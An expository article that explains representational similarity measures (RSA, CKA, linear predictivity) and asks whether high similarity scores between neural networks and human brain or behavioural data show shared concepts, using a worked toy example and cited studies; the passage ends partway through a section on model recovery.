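# Whether representational similarity scores show that neural networks and humans share concepts

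## What is compared, and the argument from a score to shared concepts

Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems, such as a neural network and a human brain, organise the same items alike in their internal states. To measure it, researchers show both systems the same pictures, words or sentences, record how each responds, and compute a score, usually a single number, that rises as the patterns in the two sets of responses agree. The method grew out of psychologists' work on similarity judgments in the 1960s and 1970s. Neuroscientists adapted it to brain recordings in the 2000s, and since the 2010s it has become a common way to compare artificial networks with people. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the underlying question back to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out if two people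 see colours the same way.

Some researchers conclude from high similarity scores that networks have concepts like ours. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave the language model LLaMA3-70B short descriptions of objects and recorded the internal state from which it names each object. Similarities between these states correlated at 0.776 with people's similarity ratings on a standard list of word pairs, compared with 0.464 for an older type of word representation. The states also matched brain activity. The team concluded that "structured, human-like conceptual representations can emerge purely from language prediction". Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, draw a similar conclusion from 4.7 million similarity choices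 by models, though they acknowledge that the models' representations are not identical to human ones. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) argues more cautiously that a model may predict the brain activity that speakers and listeners share because it captures broad regularities of meaning, yet still organise and weight particular dimensions of meaning differently from people.

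### Two tables with one row per item

The stimulus set is the items that both systems receive. Each system responds to each item with a pattern of activity. This pattern, written as a list of numbers, is the system's representation of the item. Stacking the lists gives a table.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network's representations as a matrix of activations with *N* rows, one for each input, and *D* columns, one for each unit in the chosen layer. The researcher has to choose the layer and how to present the inputs, so one model can yield somewhat different matrices for the same objects. In the LLaMA3-70B experiment, worked examples, each pairing a description with a word, came before the description of interest. The arrangement of objects inside the model after one example correlated at 0.80 with the arrangement after 120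 examples. After 24 examples, the correlation was 0.97.

No instrument can record the whole state of a human brain, so the human table depends heavily on which one researchers use. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and each voxel supplies a column. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head, so each sensor supplies a column, and researchers can build a separate table for each moment after the picture appears. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) used both methods in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. Like similar datasets, it covers many objects but very few people. Three people saw 8,740 photographs of 720 objects over 12 fMRI sessions, and four others saw 22,448 photographs of 1,854 objects during MEG. For the fMRI data,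 the team estimated the size of each voxel's response to each photograph as a single number.

Behavioural data are easier to collect. People can rate how similar two items are, or arrange many items on a screen so that similar ones lie close together. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn either kind of response into distances between items. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the others, so whether two objects are grouped together can depend on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of tomato and milk, which people may group as foods when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

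Hebart and colleagues gathered 4.70 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people online. Covering every possible triplet of their 1,854 objects would have taken 1.06 billion choices, so they fitted a model that assigns each object 66 numbers, chosen so that objects with similar numbers tend to stay together in people's choices. In the resulting table, each object has a row, and many of the 66 columns have a readable theme, such as plants or desserts. The numbers predict about 64% of choices held back from the fitting, where guessing would get a third right. This is not far below the noise ceiling, the best score possible given the noise in the human data. On odd-one-out choices from the same project, the LLaMA3-70B representations agreed with people 52% of the time. Each row of the table is reconstructed from people's behaviour. Du and colleagues likewise derived 66 columns for the models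 from the models' own odd-one-out choices, so their claim about what is inside the models rests partly on the models' behaviour.

The remaining common source is semantic feature ratings, which are human judgments of how far a property, such as being soft or dangerous, applies to what a word refers to. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, took existing ratings of about 4,442 words and asked four chatbot models for the same ratings under matching instructions. Each word's ratings form a short row of numbers. The sensory row for "pasta", for example, has six entries, one for each sense on the questionnaire. The models' ratings were close to people's on properties such as how emotionally arousing a word is, less close on the senses, and least close overall on bodily movement. The same models would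 have appeared more similar to people if the questionnaire had left out smell and movement.

The two tables have the same rows in the same order, but their columns may not correspond. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) described this problem and proposed the method of the same name (RSA), which correlates the pairwise distances in one system with those in the other. Comparing a model with a brain directly would require knowing which unit corresponds to which voxel or neuron, and nobody knows that. Even two networks of the same design have no such pairing, because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Finding the right order would not be enough, because any reversible linear transformation can mix a network's columns without changing its behavior, provided that the next layer undoes the mixing. Rating scales avoid this problem. People and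 chatbots both filled in a column for smell, so Xu, Peng and colleagues could also correlate that column directly.

A small invented example shows what is left to compare. Two systems, A and B, each place six items on two axes.

| Item | First axis, A and B | Second axis, A | Second axis, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | +5 | 2 | 2 |
| wolf | +5 | 1 | −3 |
| cat | +5 | −3 | 1 |
| hammer | −5 | 2 | 2 |
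| saw | −5 | 1 | −3 |
| axe | −5 | −3 | 1 |

Both systems put the animals at one end of the first axis and the tools at the other, but they differ on the second axis. A places the dog beside the wolf and some way from the cat, as a zoologist would. B places the dog beside the cat, with the wolf farther away, as a pet owner might. Among the tools, A pairs the hammer with the saw, while B pairs it with the axe, which people also swing.

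The table makes the comparison look easier than it is, because its axes already correspond. Suppose that a researcher received B's numbers after a quarter turn. The dog would move from (5, 2) to (−2, 5), and every other row would change as well, but the distances between items would stay the same. A system's representational geometry is the set of distances between its representations of the stimuli. Many similarity measures compare geometries to avoid pairing columns, while others fit a mathematical map from one table's columns to the other's. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, point out that comparing geometries discards the coordinates and characterises each item only by its relations to the other items, so the comparison depends heavily on which other items the researcher included.

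### What having a concept can mean

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes views of them as mental representations, abilities or abstract meanings. To judge a similarity score, it is more useful to ask what a system must get right to have the concept of a dog.

To have the concept of a dog, a system might have to tell dogs from everything else. A and B both pass a coarser test of this kind, since the sign of the first axis separates animals from tools without error. The system might also have to sort by the right features. Children say that an animal born a skunk remains a skunk even if it comes to look and act like a cat. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites this finding as evidence that people look past appearances to some hidden essence. A system that sorted by fur pattern would agree with the children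 about ordinary skunks but not about a skunk that had come to look like a cat.

Concepts also support inferences. Suppose each system learns that dogs carry a certain parasite and extends this to whatever it represents as nearest to dogs. A will then infer that wolves carry the parasite, and B will infer that cats do. This difference can't be predicted from their perfect agreement on animals and tools.

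Finally, a concept has to refer to the right things, and how someone sorts things is a poor guide to what their concept refers to. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles will misapply the word, but the belief is still about arthritis, which is why a doctor can correct it. The numbers in the table don't show what a representation refers to, since the label "dog" beside the first row came from the experimenter.

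### The inference in five premises

People often infer shared concepts from matching responses, and cognitive scientists have long inferred what is in their subjects' minds from their behaviour. It would be odd to accept similarity judgments as evidence about two people but exclude them for a network. But two people have the same kind of brain and body and learned their words in broadly similar ways, so it is reasonable to assume a good deal about them that the score itself does not establish. The inference relies on five such assumptions, and each needs separate support when it is applied to a network.

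1. **The score is higher than it would be if nothing were shared.** A similarity score has no natural unit, so 0.5 may be impressive or trivial. Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech models with the acoustic layout of vowels, on a scale where the layout compared with itself came to 0.99997. A network that had learned only from images, and never from speech, still reached 0.33.

2. **What raises the score is the structure of interest, and not one strong contrast or a simple property.** In the worked example the gap between animals and tools is far wider than any gap within either group. A measure that gives most weight to wide gaps could rate A and B as close relatives while they disagree about what a dog is most like. The cause may also be a confound, a property that goes along with the one of interest in the stimulus set and could produce the score by itself. If every animal in a set of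 photographs stood on grass and every tool lay on a bench, two systems that registered only the background would match very well.

3. **The match holds beyond the items tested.** Reduce the stimulus set to the dog and the hammer, and A and B become identical. Real stimulus sets are larger but still selective: the 1,854 objects in THINGS-data are all things that one can photograph and name, so a match on them leaves open how a network represents promises or debts. Researchers decide which items to admit, and whether to lump them into categories, before they apply any measure, and a better measure cannot repair a poor choice.

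4. **The match rests on the same features, and each system uses them.** The +5 that A and B both assign to animals could come from eyes and fur in one system and, in the other, from the words that usually surround animal names. It could also be idle, present in the activity but without effect on anything the system goes on to do. van den Bosch and colleagues note that researchers can compare two tables of activity whether or not either system represents the items in a meaningful way; representing something would imply that the system uses the activity in some computation, or at the very least that the activity carries information about the items. There is some evidence of use in language models. Across the models that Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested, those whose geometry was closer to LLaMA3-70B's also did better on language understanding and reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. That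 is a strong association. It falls short of showing that any model consults the geometry when it answers, because models with more parameters and more training data tended to have the closer geometry too, and scale could improve their answers by another route.

5. **Systems that use the same structure have the same concepts.** The other premises, if true, establish a shared structure that both systems put to work, and experiments can test each of them. This one depends on what a concept is. If meaning arises from the relationships among concepts, a view that Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite in support of language models, then sharing enough of the structure comes close to sharing the concepts. Externalists about meaning disagree, since on their view reference depends partly on a thinker's connections with the world, and two thinkers alike in every internal respect could have "water" thoughts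 about different substances.

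## Comparing distances between items: RSA and CKA

RSA and CKA (centred kernel alignment) avoid the problem of unmatched columns by first comparing items within each system. Both methods turn a system's table into a square matrix with one row and one column per item. In RSA the entries are distances between items. In CKA they are inner products, which are large when two items have strong and similar patterns. The matrices for two systems have the same size and order, so a researcher can compare them entry by entry and summarise the result as one number. For systems A and B in the worked example, that number ranges from 0.46 to 0.97, depending on which standard version of the methods the researcher picks.

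### RSA: distances, then a correlation

The researcher first chooses a distance. The most familiar is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two items' representations x and y:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …]

Six items make 15 pairs, and N items make N(N − 1)/2. Researchers call the full grid of distances a representational dissimilarity matrix. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a summary of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises. The distances for A and B are as follows.

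| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| dog and wolf; hammer and saw | 1 | 5 |
| wolf and cat; saw and axe | 4 | 4 |
| dog and cat; hammer and axe | 5 | 1 |
| any animal and any tool | 10 to 11.2 | 10 to 11.2 |

Many brain studies have instead used correlation distance, which is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two items' patterns across the columns. It disregards how strongly a brain region responds overall and keeps only the shape of the pattern. van den Bosch and colleagues warn that this can make two stimuli that barely drive a region look far apart, even though the activity can't be used to distinguish them. Their patterns are pure noise and correlate at about zero, so their correlation distance is about 1. (The worked example needs Euclidean distance because it has only two columns, and any two pairs of numbers correlate at exactly +1 or −1.) Mahalanobis distance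 measures the gap between patterns relative to the noise, so it gives less weight to unreliable voxels.

Noise also makes measured distances too long on average, since random errors push two patterns apart even when the true patterns are identical. If every item is equally noisy, all the squared distances grow by the same amount, so their correlation with a model's distances doesn't change. But unequal or correlated noise can favour the wrong model. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, simulated recordings that contained only noise, slightly correlated between items next to each other in the sequence, and compared how well two models fitted them. In about 77% of runs, the usual correlation picked the model that grouped neighbouring items, whereas an unbiased method would pick it in half. Their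 remedy is a cross-validated distance, which multiplies the difference between two patterns in one set of scans by the corresponding difference in an independent set, so that the errors cancel on average.

The second choice is how to correlate the two lists of distances. Pearson correlation measures how closely the distances in one system rise in a straight line with those in the other. Spearman correlation uses the distances' ranks instead of their values, so it suits a model that predicts only that items of the same kind lie closer together than items of different kinds. Kendall's τa also uses only order. It is the number of pairs of distances that are in the same order in both systems, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

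On the 15 distances of the worked example, Pearson correlation is 0.83, Spearman 0.77 and Kendall's τa 0.46. Yet A and B rank the three distances between animals in opposite orders, so a Spearman correlation over those distances alone would be −1. The same is true of the three distances between tools. The overall scores are positive because nine of the 15 pairs join an animal to a tool, and both systems place those pairs far apart.

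The choice of correlation can matter much less in real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) used RSA to map which parts of the brain respond alike across people looking at scenes. Switching from Pearson to Spearman gave a nearly identical map, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.99.

### Linear CKA: inner products, then an overlap

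*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA to compare neural networks. Khaous and Wisniewski note that in RSA the analyst chooses both the distance measure and the correlation measure, while the definition of CKA fixes its equivalents of both. Linear CKA, the usual version, has three steps.

1. **Centre the columns.** Subtract each column's mean, so that every column averages zero across the items. The columns in the worked example already do.

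2. **Compute the inner products.** For each pair of items, multiply their numbers column by column and add the results. The inner product of dog and wolf is 5 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 27 in A and 5 × 5 + 2 × (−3) = 19 in B. The inner product of dog and hammer is −21 in both. Call the resulting matrices K for A and L for B.

3. **Compute the normalised overlap.** Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the value that a perfect match would give:

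CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

For A and B, linear CKA is 22,516 / 23,284, or about 0.97. It cannot be negative, and it equals 1 only when one matrix is a multiple of the other.

To see why the score is so high, it helps to rewrite the formula in terms of each system's principal directions. These are perpendicular directions through the cloud of items, in order of how widely the items spread along them. Let λᵢ be the sum of the items' squared positions along A's direction i, which is proportional to the variance, and let uᵢ be the list of those positions, rescaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for B. As Kornblith and colleagues show, linear CKA is then

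CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ μⱼ²)

The squared term measures how well direction i in A matches direction j in B, and it is multiplied by the variances of both directions. In the worked example, the principal directions are the two axes, and their variances are in the ratio 150 to 28. The systems agree perfectly on the first axis, which contributes 150 × 150 × 1 = 22,500. On the second axis the match is only 1/49, which contributes 28 × 28 × 1/49 = 16. The first axis carries 84% of the variance in each system but has about 97% of the weight in the score, because the variances are multiplied together. If the second axes were unrelated, CKA would still be 0.966. Whether a dog is closer to a wolf or to a cat therefore affects the score by about 0.03 at most.

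CKA also has nonlinear versions, which replace the inner product with another function of two items' patterns. A common choice is the radial basis function, which makes similarity fall off with distance at a rate set by a parameter called the bandwidth. Kornblith and colleagues found that this version gave results close to linear CKA in most of their experiments. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the standard estimate of CKA tends to be too high when there are few items.

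### What each measure ignores

A measure's invariances are the changes that, by design, do not affect its score. The quarter turn of system B, which left the distances between items unchanged, also leaves their inner products unchanged. RSA on Euclidean distances and linear CKA therefore give the same scores before and after any rotation, reflection or reordering of the columns. Shifting all the items together does not change the scores either, because distances depend only on differences and CKA centres the columns. Multiplying a whole table by a constant also has no effect, which is useful when one table holds spikes per second and the other holds changes in blood oxygen.

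The choice of measures within RSA affects which transformations leave the score unchanged. Spearman correlation is unaffected by any stretching of the distances that preserves their order. Correlation distance stays the same when a constant is added to every column of one item's pattern, but rotation can change it, because a rotation can change a pattern's average across columns.

Stretching a single axis can change both RSA and CKA scores. If A and B both stretch their second axis fivefold, linear CKA between them falls from 0.97 to 0.06, and RSA with Pearson correlation falls from 0.83 to −0.44. Both systems keep the same information, since each still separates animals from tools perfectly and a later layer could undo the stretch by dividing by five. Twenty-five copies of the second column would change the distances exactly as much as the fivefold stretch does. *Contravariance Theory* (2026)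 notes more generally that scaling or duplicating features changes how much each of them counts towards linear CKA.

### Why CKA does not ignore every linear change

If a network can behave identically after its units have been stretched and mixed, it seems reasonable to want a measure that ignores all such changes. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is one. It finds the combinations of columns in one table that correlate best with combinations of columns in the other, then averages the correlations or their squares. For A and B, the squared correlations are 1 and 1/49, so their average is 0.51. Stretching the axes does not change this average.

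Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to practically any representation with at least as many columns as there are items. Suppose two tables, X and Y, have N items each and at least N columns, and no item's row in either table is a weighted sum of the other rows. Some invertible matrix then turns X into Y. Since the measure ignores that transformation, it must score X and Y identically against any third system, which makes it useless for distinguishing a good match from a bad one.

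This situation is common in comparisons with the brain, where a study may have a hundred images and several hundred voxels. Rotations avoid this problem because they preserve distances, so no rotation can make two tables with different distances match, however many columns they have.

The team also argued that a similarity measure should take the variance of each direction into account. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to learn high-variance directions first, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar highest-variance directions. A measure that ignores variance would give two networks the same score whether they shared only their highest-variance directions or only their lowest-variance ones.

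"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The test was to find, for each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another. An answer counted as correct if it was the layer in the same position. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression. Two versions of CCA scored 1.4% and 10.6%, no better than guessing among the nine layers. But on Transformers, the design behind today's language models, all the measures did reasonably well.

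The test is good evidence that CKA can rank layers within one design. It is weaker evidence about what a given value means, because the researchers assumed that layers in the same position ought to match, and the test doesn't establish how similar two layers must be to score 0.97. They also found that in the layer before the output, the networks shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in the training data. A high score between two such networks can therefore reflect their agreement about the ten classes without showing how each network arranges the pictures within a class.

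### CKA as a form of RSA

Diedrichsen and colleagues showed that linear CKA is a particular version of RSA, although the two measures' scores differ by 0.14 or more on the worked example. Their argument starts from the fact that the squared distance between items i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K is the matrix of inner products. Once the columns are centred, the distance matrix and K therefore contain the same information.

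Three changes turn ordinary RSA into linear CKA, and the worked example shows what each one does to the score:

- **Square the distances.** This gives more weight to long distances, and the Pearson correlation rises from 0.83 to 0.93.
- **Stop subtracting the mean distance.** A Pearson correlation removes the average of each list first. Without that step it becomes a cosine similarity, which is 0.98.
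- **Whiten the distances.** The distances from dog to wolf and from dog to cat both depend on the measurement of the dog, so an error in that measurement affects both. Whitening corrects for these shared errors. It brings the score to 22,516 / 23,284, exactly the value of linear CKA.

The match is exact if the noise is independent and equally strong for every item and the distances are not cross-validated. Diedrichsen and colleagues used whitening because, in simulations based on three fMRI experiments, it made RSA better at identifying which of several models had produced the data. The benefit grows with the number of items, because the average distance is much noisier than most of the differences between distances.

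Leaving in the mean distance also makes high scores easier to get. A third system that placed all six items equally far apart would not separate animals from tools, yet its linear CKA with A would be 0.52. Diedrichsen and colleagues warn that scores of this type are often close to 1 for most models, and they suggest comparing every model with one in which all items are equally distinct. A Pearson correlation of the distances has a more natural zero, since it is zero when the two lists have no linear relationship.

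In *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, Williams (2024) reached a similar result more simply by adding a mean-centring step to RSA. Williams (2025) extended it to the nonlinear versions in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*. Typical RSA implementations omit the centring step, so their scores still differ from CKA scores. When a paper reports a high CKA score and a lower RSA score for the same data, the gap may come from this difference in implementation alone. On the scene data described earlier, results from CKA and Pearson RSA correlated at 0.91 across brain areas. CKA gave higher alignment than RSA in a region that responds to objects and lower alignment in early visual cortex, which the researchers attribute to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant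 directions.

CKA also has a more favourable interpretation. Williams and co-authors (2024) show that it measures how far the best linear readouts from two systems agree, averaged over many possible tasks. A readout is a weighted sum of a system's activity, of the kind a later brain region might compute, so a high CKA is evidence about what other parts of each system could easily extract. Because CKA is an average, it can still hide disagreement on particular tasks. A and B would agree on readouts that separate animals from tools, but much less on one that groups the dog with the wolf.

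### Monkeys, humans and networks

RSA owes much of its influence to a comparison between monkeys and humans. *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) examined inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing. It used responses to the same 92 pictures of objects, measured in 674 neurons in two monkeys and in 316 voxels in each of four people. For each species, the study calculated the correlation distance between every pair of pictures, giving 4,186 distances. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.49, and none of 10,000 random shuffles of the picture labels produced a correlation as high.

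The researchers then repeated the comparison on subsets of the pairs.

| Pairs of pictures | Correlation between monkey and human distances |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both human faces | −0.05 |

These figures rule out the problem in the worked example, where all the agreement came from one broad contrast. Within categories, the similarities between pictures in monkey cortex also correlated with those in human cortex, though less for objects than for animals and people. The researchers found no significant correlation within human faces, animal faces or nonhuman bodies, but each of these sets had only 12 pictures, so the test could easily have missed a modest one. For faces, the researchers suggest that each species may represent its own kind in a special way.

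"Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey" reports a moderate correlation between the distances separating objects in monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex and those in human IT, and infers that primate IT "may host a common code" for objects. This inference has some support, because simple models based on colour, outline or early visual processing did not reproduce the clusters of faces, bodies and inanimate objects that appeared in both species. But in the human data, distances in IT correlated at 0.38 with distances in early visual cortex, which showed hardly any grouping by category, so some of the match between species may come from the shapes of the objects. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a point, and the people also had to report when it changed colour, so the experiment did not test whether either species used the matching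 distances to recognise or sort anything.

Human distances measured with fMRI depend on the further assumption that the brain gives similar patterns to similar stimuli and that those patterns survive averaging over the roughly one million neurons in a voxel. Guest and Love show in *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* that fMRI cannot recover similarities otherwise. RSA would fail altogether if, as in one of their examples, every item had a distinct pattern but all pairs were equally dissimilar, because the distances would then give no information about which items belong together.

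Six years later, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, applied the method to artificial networks. They compared 37 model representations with IT cortex, using 96 pictures and Kendall's τa. Most were older computer vision systems, none of which scored above 0.14 against human IT. A combination of 27 of them reached 0.17. The best score, 0.24, came from the seventh layer of a deep network trained to classify objects using 1.2 million labelled photographs. τa usually gives smaller values than other correlations, and noise limited how high any model could score. The researchers estimated this noise ceiling to be between 0.26 and 0.48, so the network fell just below the range.

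Their score reached the range only after they altered the network's representation. Using 884 other pictures, they trained three classifiers on the seventh layer to separate animate from inanimate objects, faces from other things, and bodies from other things. They then combined the classifiers' outputs with the network's eight layers and fitted 11 weights so that the resulting distances resembled those in human IT. To guard against overfitting, they fitted the weights on 88 pictures at a time and tested them on the remaining eight. The combined model scored 0.38, so they concluded that it fully explained their data, apart from the noise.

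So the representation that matched human cortex was one that the researchers had built from the network, partly by fitting it to the brain. Their laboratory, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, left out the "may" in the paper's title when it headed its summary *Deep convolutional neural net model explains IT object representational space*, although the summary does mention the remixing. Before the remixing, the seventh layer could already separate animate from inanimate objects with 96% accuracy, but that distinction accounted for less of the distance between items than it does in IT.

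*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, a 2021 follow-up, found the same pattern across networks of different designs. Reweighting their features to fit human IT improved the match by 124%, and after training and fitting, all the designs did equally well. This suggests that training a network to recognise objects does not readily give its features the same relative prominence that they have in the brain. The standard forms of RSA and CKA do not allow such reweighting. Whether the mismatch counts as a real difference between networks and people depends on whether a comparison should allow it.

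## Predicting human responses from network activity: linear predictivity

Unlike the standard forms of RSA and CKA, linear predictivity allows a network's units to be reweighted. A researcher fits a linear map from the units to human responses, then measures how well the map predicts responses to items not used in the fitting. The responses can be voxel activity, choices or, in monkeys, the firing of neurons. Brain-Score, a public ranking of artificial networks as models of the primate visual system, relies on such scores.

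### Fitting and testing the map

X is the network's table and Y is the human one. The map from X to Y is a grid of weights, β, and each voxel's predicted response is a weighted sum of the network's unit activities. Ordinary regression picks the weights that minimize the squared errors. But when a layer has more units than there are items, ordinary regression can fit anything, just as CCA can. Almost any five columns of random numbers, plus a constant, would reproduce system B's six rows exactly.

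Ridge regression, the usual remedy, minimises

‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared errors, and the second is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a penalty λ. Directions along which the network's activity varies widely need only small weights to have a large effect, so the penalty makes the map rely more on these directions.

Cross-validation guards against overfitting. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) split the items into five parts, fitted the map on four, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. They chose λ by splitting the training items again, so the test items had no influence on it. The score was the median correlation between predicted and actual responses across the units they were predicting.

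Predicting responses to language takes some extra steps. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026), three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts in an fMRI scanner. The team gave a language model each word along with the text before it, downsampled the model's activity to match the scanner's rate, and added copies delayed by one to four scans, because blood oxygen lags behind neural activity. They then used ridge regression to predict the responses of roughly 90,000 voxels per person. Sentence length and position can also predict part of such a recording, so a good prediction doesn't necessarily come from meaning.

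Researchers report the result in different units. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) averages the correlation over voxels and divides it by an estimated noise ceiling of 0.32, so a raw correlation of 0.16 would become a score of 0.5. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, square the noise-corrected correlation and give it as a percentage, which would turn 0.5 into 25%. Another common score is R², the share of variance explained:

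R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (total squared variation)

It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average.

Suppose a researcher predicts B from A in the worked example, using all six items and no penalty. A's first axis predicts B's first axis perfectly, so R² is 1. For the second axis, the best weight is −1/7 and R² is 1/49, or about 0.02. Weighting the two R² values by the variance of B's axes gives 0.85, while a plain average gives 0.51. Both scores come from the same fitted map and differ only in how much B's second axis counts.

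Both figures are in-sample, meaning that the map was fitted to the same items it predicts. If the researcher leaves out one item at a time and predicts it from the others, the first axis is still predicted perfectly, but R² on the second falls to about −2. The map places the dog at −2.4 on that axis, for example, when its true position is 2. The variance-weighted score is then 0.52 and the plain average is −0.51. Six items are far too few for a serious test, but a fall in R² on left-out items is typical when there is no underlying relationship.

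### What a fitted map overlooks

Stretching A's second axis fivefold would lower linear CKA between A and B to 0.21, but a regression without a penalty would predict B exactly as well as before. Linear predictivity therefore measures whether a weighted sum of a network's activity can recover the distinctions in the human data. It is a poor measure of how prominent those distinctions are in the network.

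*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) points out that a network could process images much as people do and still not match them fully without some fitting, which is a reason to allow it. People also differ from one another. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) uses such differences between animals to decide how much fitting to allow. It proposes that the maps between a model and a brain should be of the kind that relates one animal's responses to another's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) sets a similar standard for the result, requiring a model's activity to be indistinguishable from a brain's within the range of variation between individuals.

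With a flexible map, very different networks get nearly the same score. Han and colleagues compared networks of many designs on recordings from monkeys, and the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.03 in three of the four visual areas, including IT. The exception was V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where networks built with V1's known properties scored clearly higher. Similar scores could mean that the designs are equally good models of the brain, or that the method cannot distinguish between them.

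Linear predictivity can also suggest a similarity that doesn't exist. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in a person's visual cortex from captions of the pictures the person is looking at, and some researchers took this as a sign that human vision is aligned with language. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) repeated the procedure with four people and six macaques, using the same 1,000 captioned photographs, and found a markedly similar pattern of scores in both species. Macaques have no language, so the models' success in people isn't good evidence that language shapes human visual cortex. More likely, the models succeed because captions and visual cortex both carry information about what is in the picture.

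A network that predicts neurons' responses accurately may still not be good at controlling them. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) note in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that such networks vary dramatically in how well the images researchers generate with them drive the intended neurons.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Unlike RSA and CKA, linear predictivity depends on which system is used to predict the other. If a system C has only the first axis of the worked example, A predicts C perfectly. But C has no information about A's second axis, so it predicts A with a score of 0.84 weighted by variance, or 0.50 as a plain average. A test that runs only from network to brain therefore never penalises the network for distinctions that the brain lacks.

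Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, predicted each network unit from neurons in macaque IT cortex, instead of predicting the neurons from the network. Networks that explained about half the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, released with the study's journal publication in March 2026, the researchers used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against natural backgrounds. They used another 300 images in other styles, such as drawings and outlines.

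The asymmetry may arise because a recording covers only a small sample of the neurons in IT, too few to predict much. Muzellec and Kar found no such asymmetry when they compared monkeys with each other, which suggests that a sample of this size can support prediction in both directions. But one monkey's neurons are easier to predict than a layer with many more dimensions, so a larger sample might still predict some of the units that now seem to have no counterpart in the brain.

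The units that the neurons could predict also predicted behaviour better. This supports the forward score, because it suggests that the overlap the score detects includes features that matter for recognising objects. But it also means that a network scoring 50% may have a good deal of activity with no counterpart in IT.

Kostousov and colleagues showed that training can change the asymmetry. Without using neural recordings, they trained vision networks on unlabelled photographs with an extra term that made the variance fall off more steeply from one principal direction to the next. In the networks with the steepest falloff, IT neurons explained 29% of the variance in the network's units, up from 12%, while the network's effective dimensionality fell. The researchers describe the loss in the forward direction as modest. Their combined score, the harmonic mean of the two directions, rose from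 about 20% to 31%, which implies that forward prediction fell from over 40% to about a third.

The experiment shows that a higher reverse score can mean either that the network has dropped features the brain lacks or that it has just become simpler. If a network concentrates its variance in a few directions, its units become more alike, and neurons that carry those directions can predict more of the units.

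### Whether the best-fitting model is the right one

When one network predicts human data better than another, researchers usually conclude that its representation is more like the human one. They cannot check this directly because the true human representation is unknown. In a model-recovery test, they replace the human data with data from a known network and check whether the usual analysis identifies that network.

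Avitan and Golan ran such a test on the odd-one-out task. They took 20 vision networks of varied design and training and recorded each one's final layer of representation for the 1,854 object photographs. A fitted matrix W then transformed each network's table. The similarity S between two objects is the inner product of their transformed rows, and the network tends to pick as odd one out whichever object is left over from the most similar pair:

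P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

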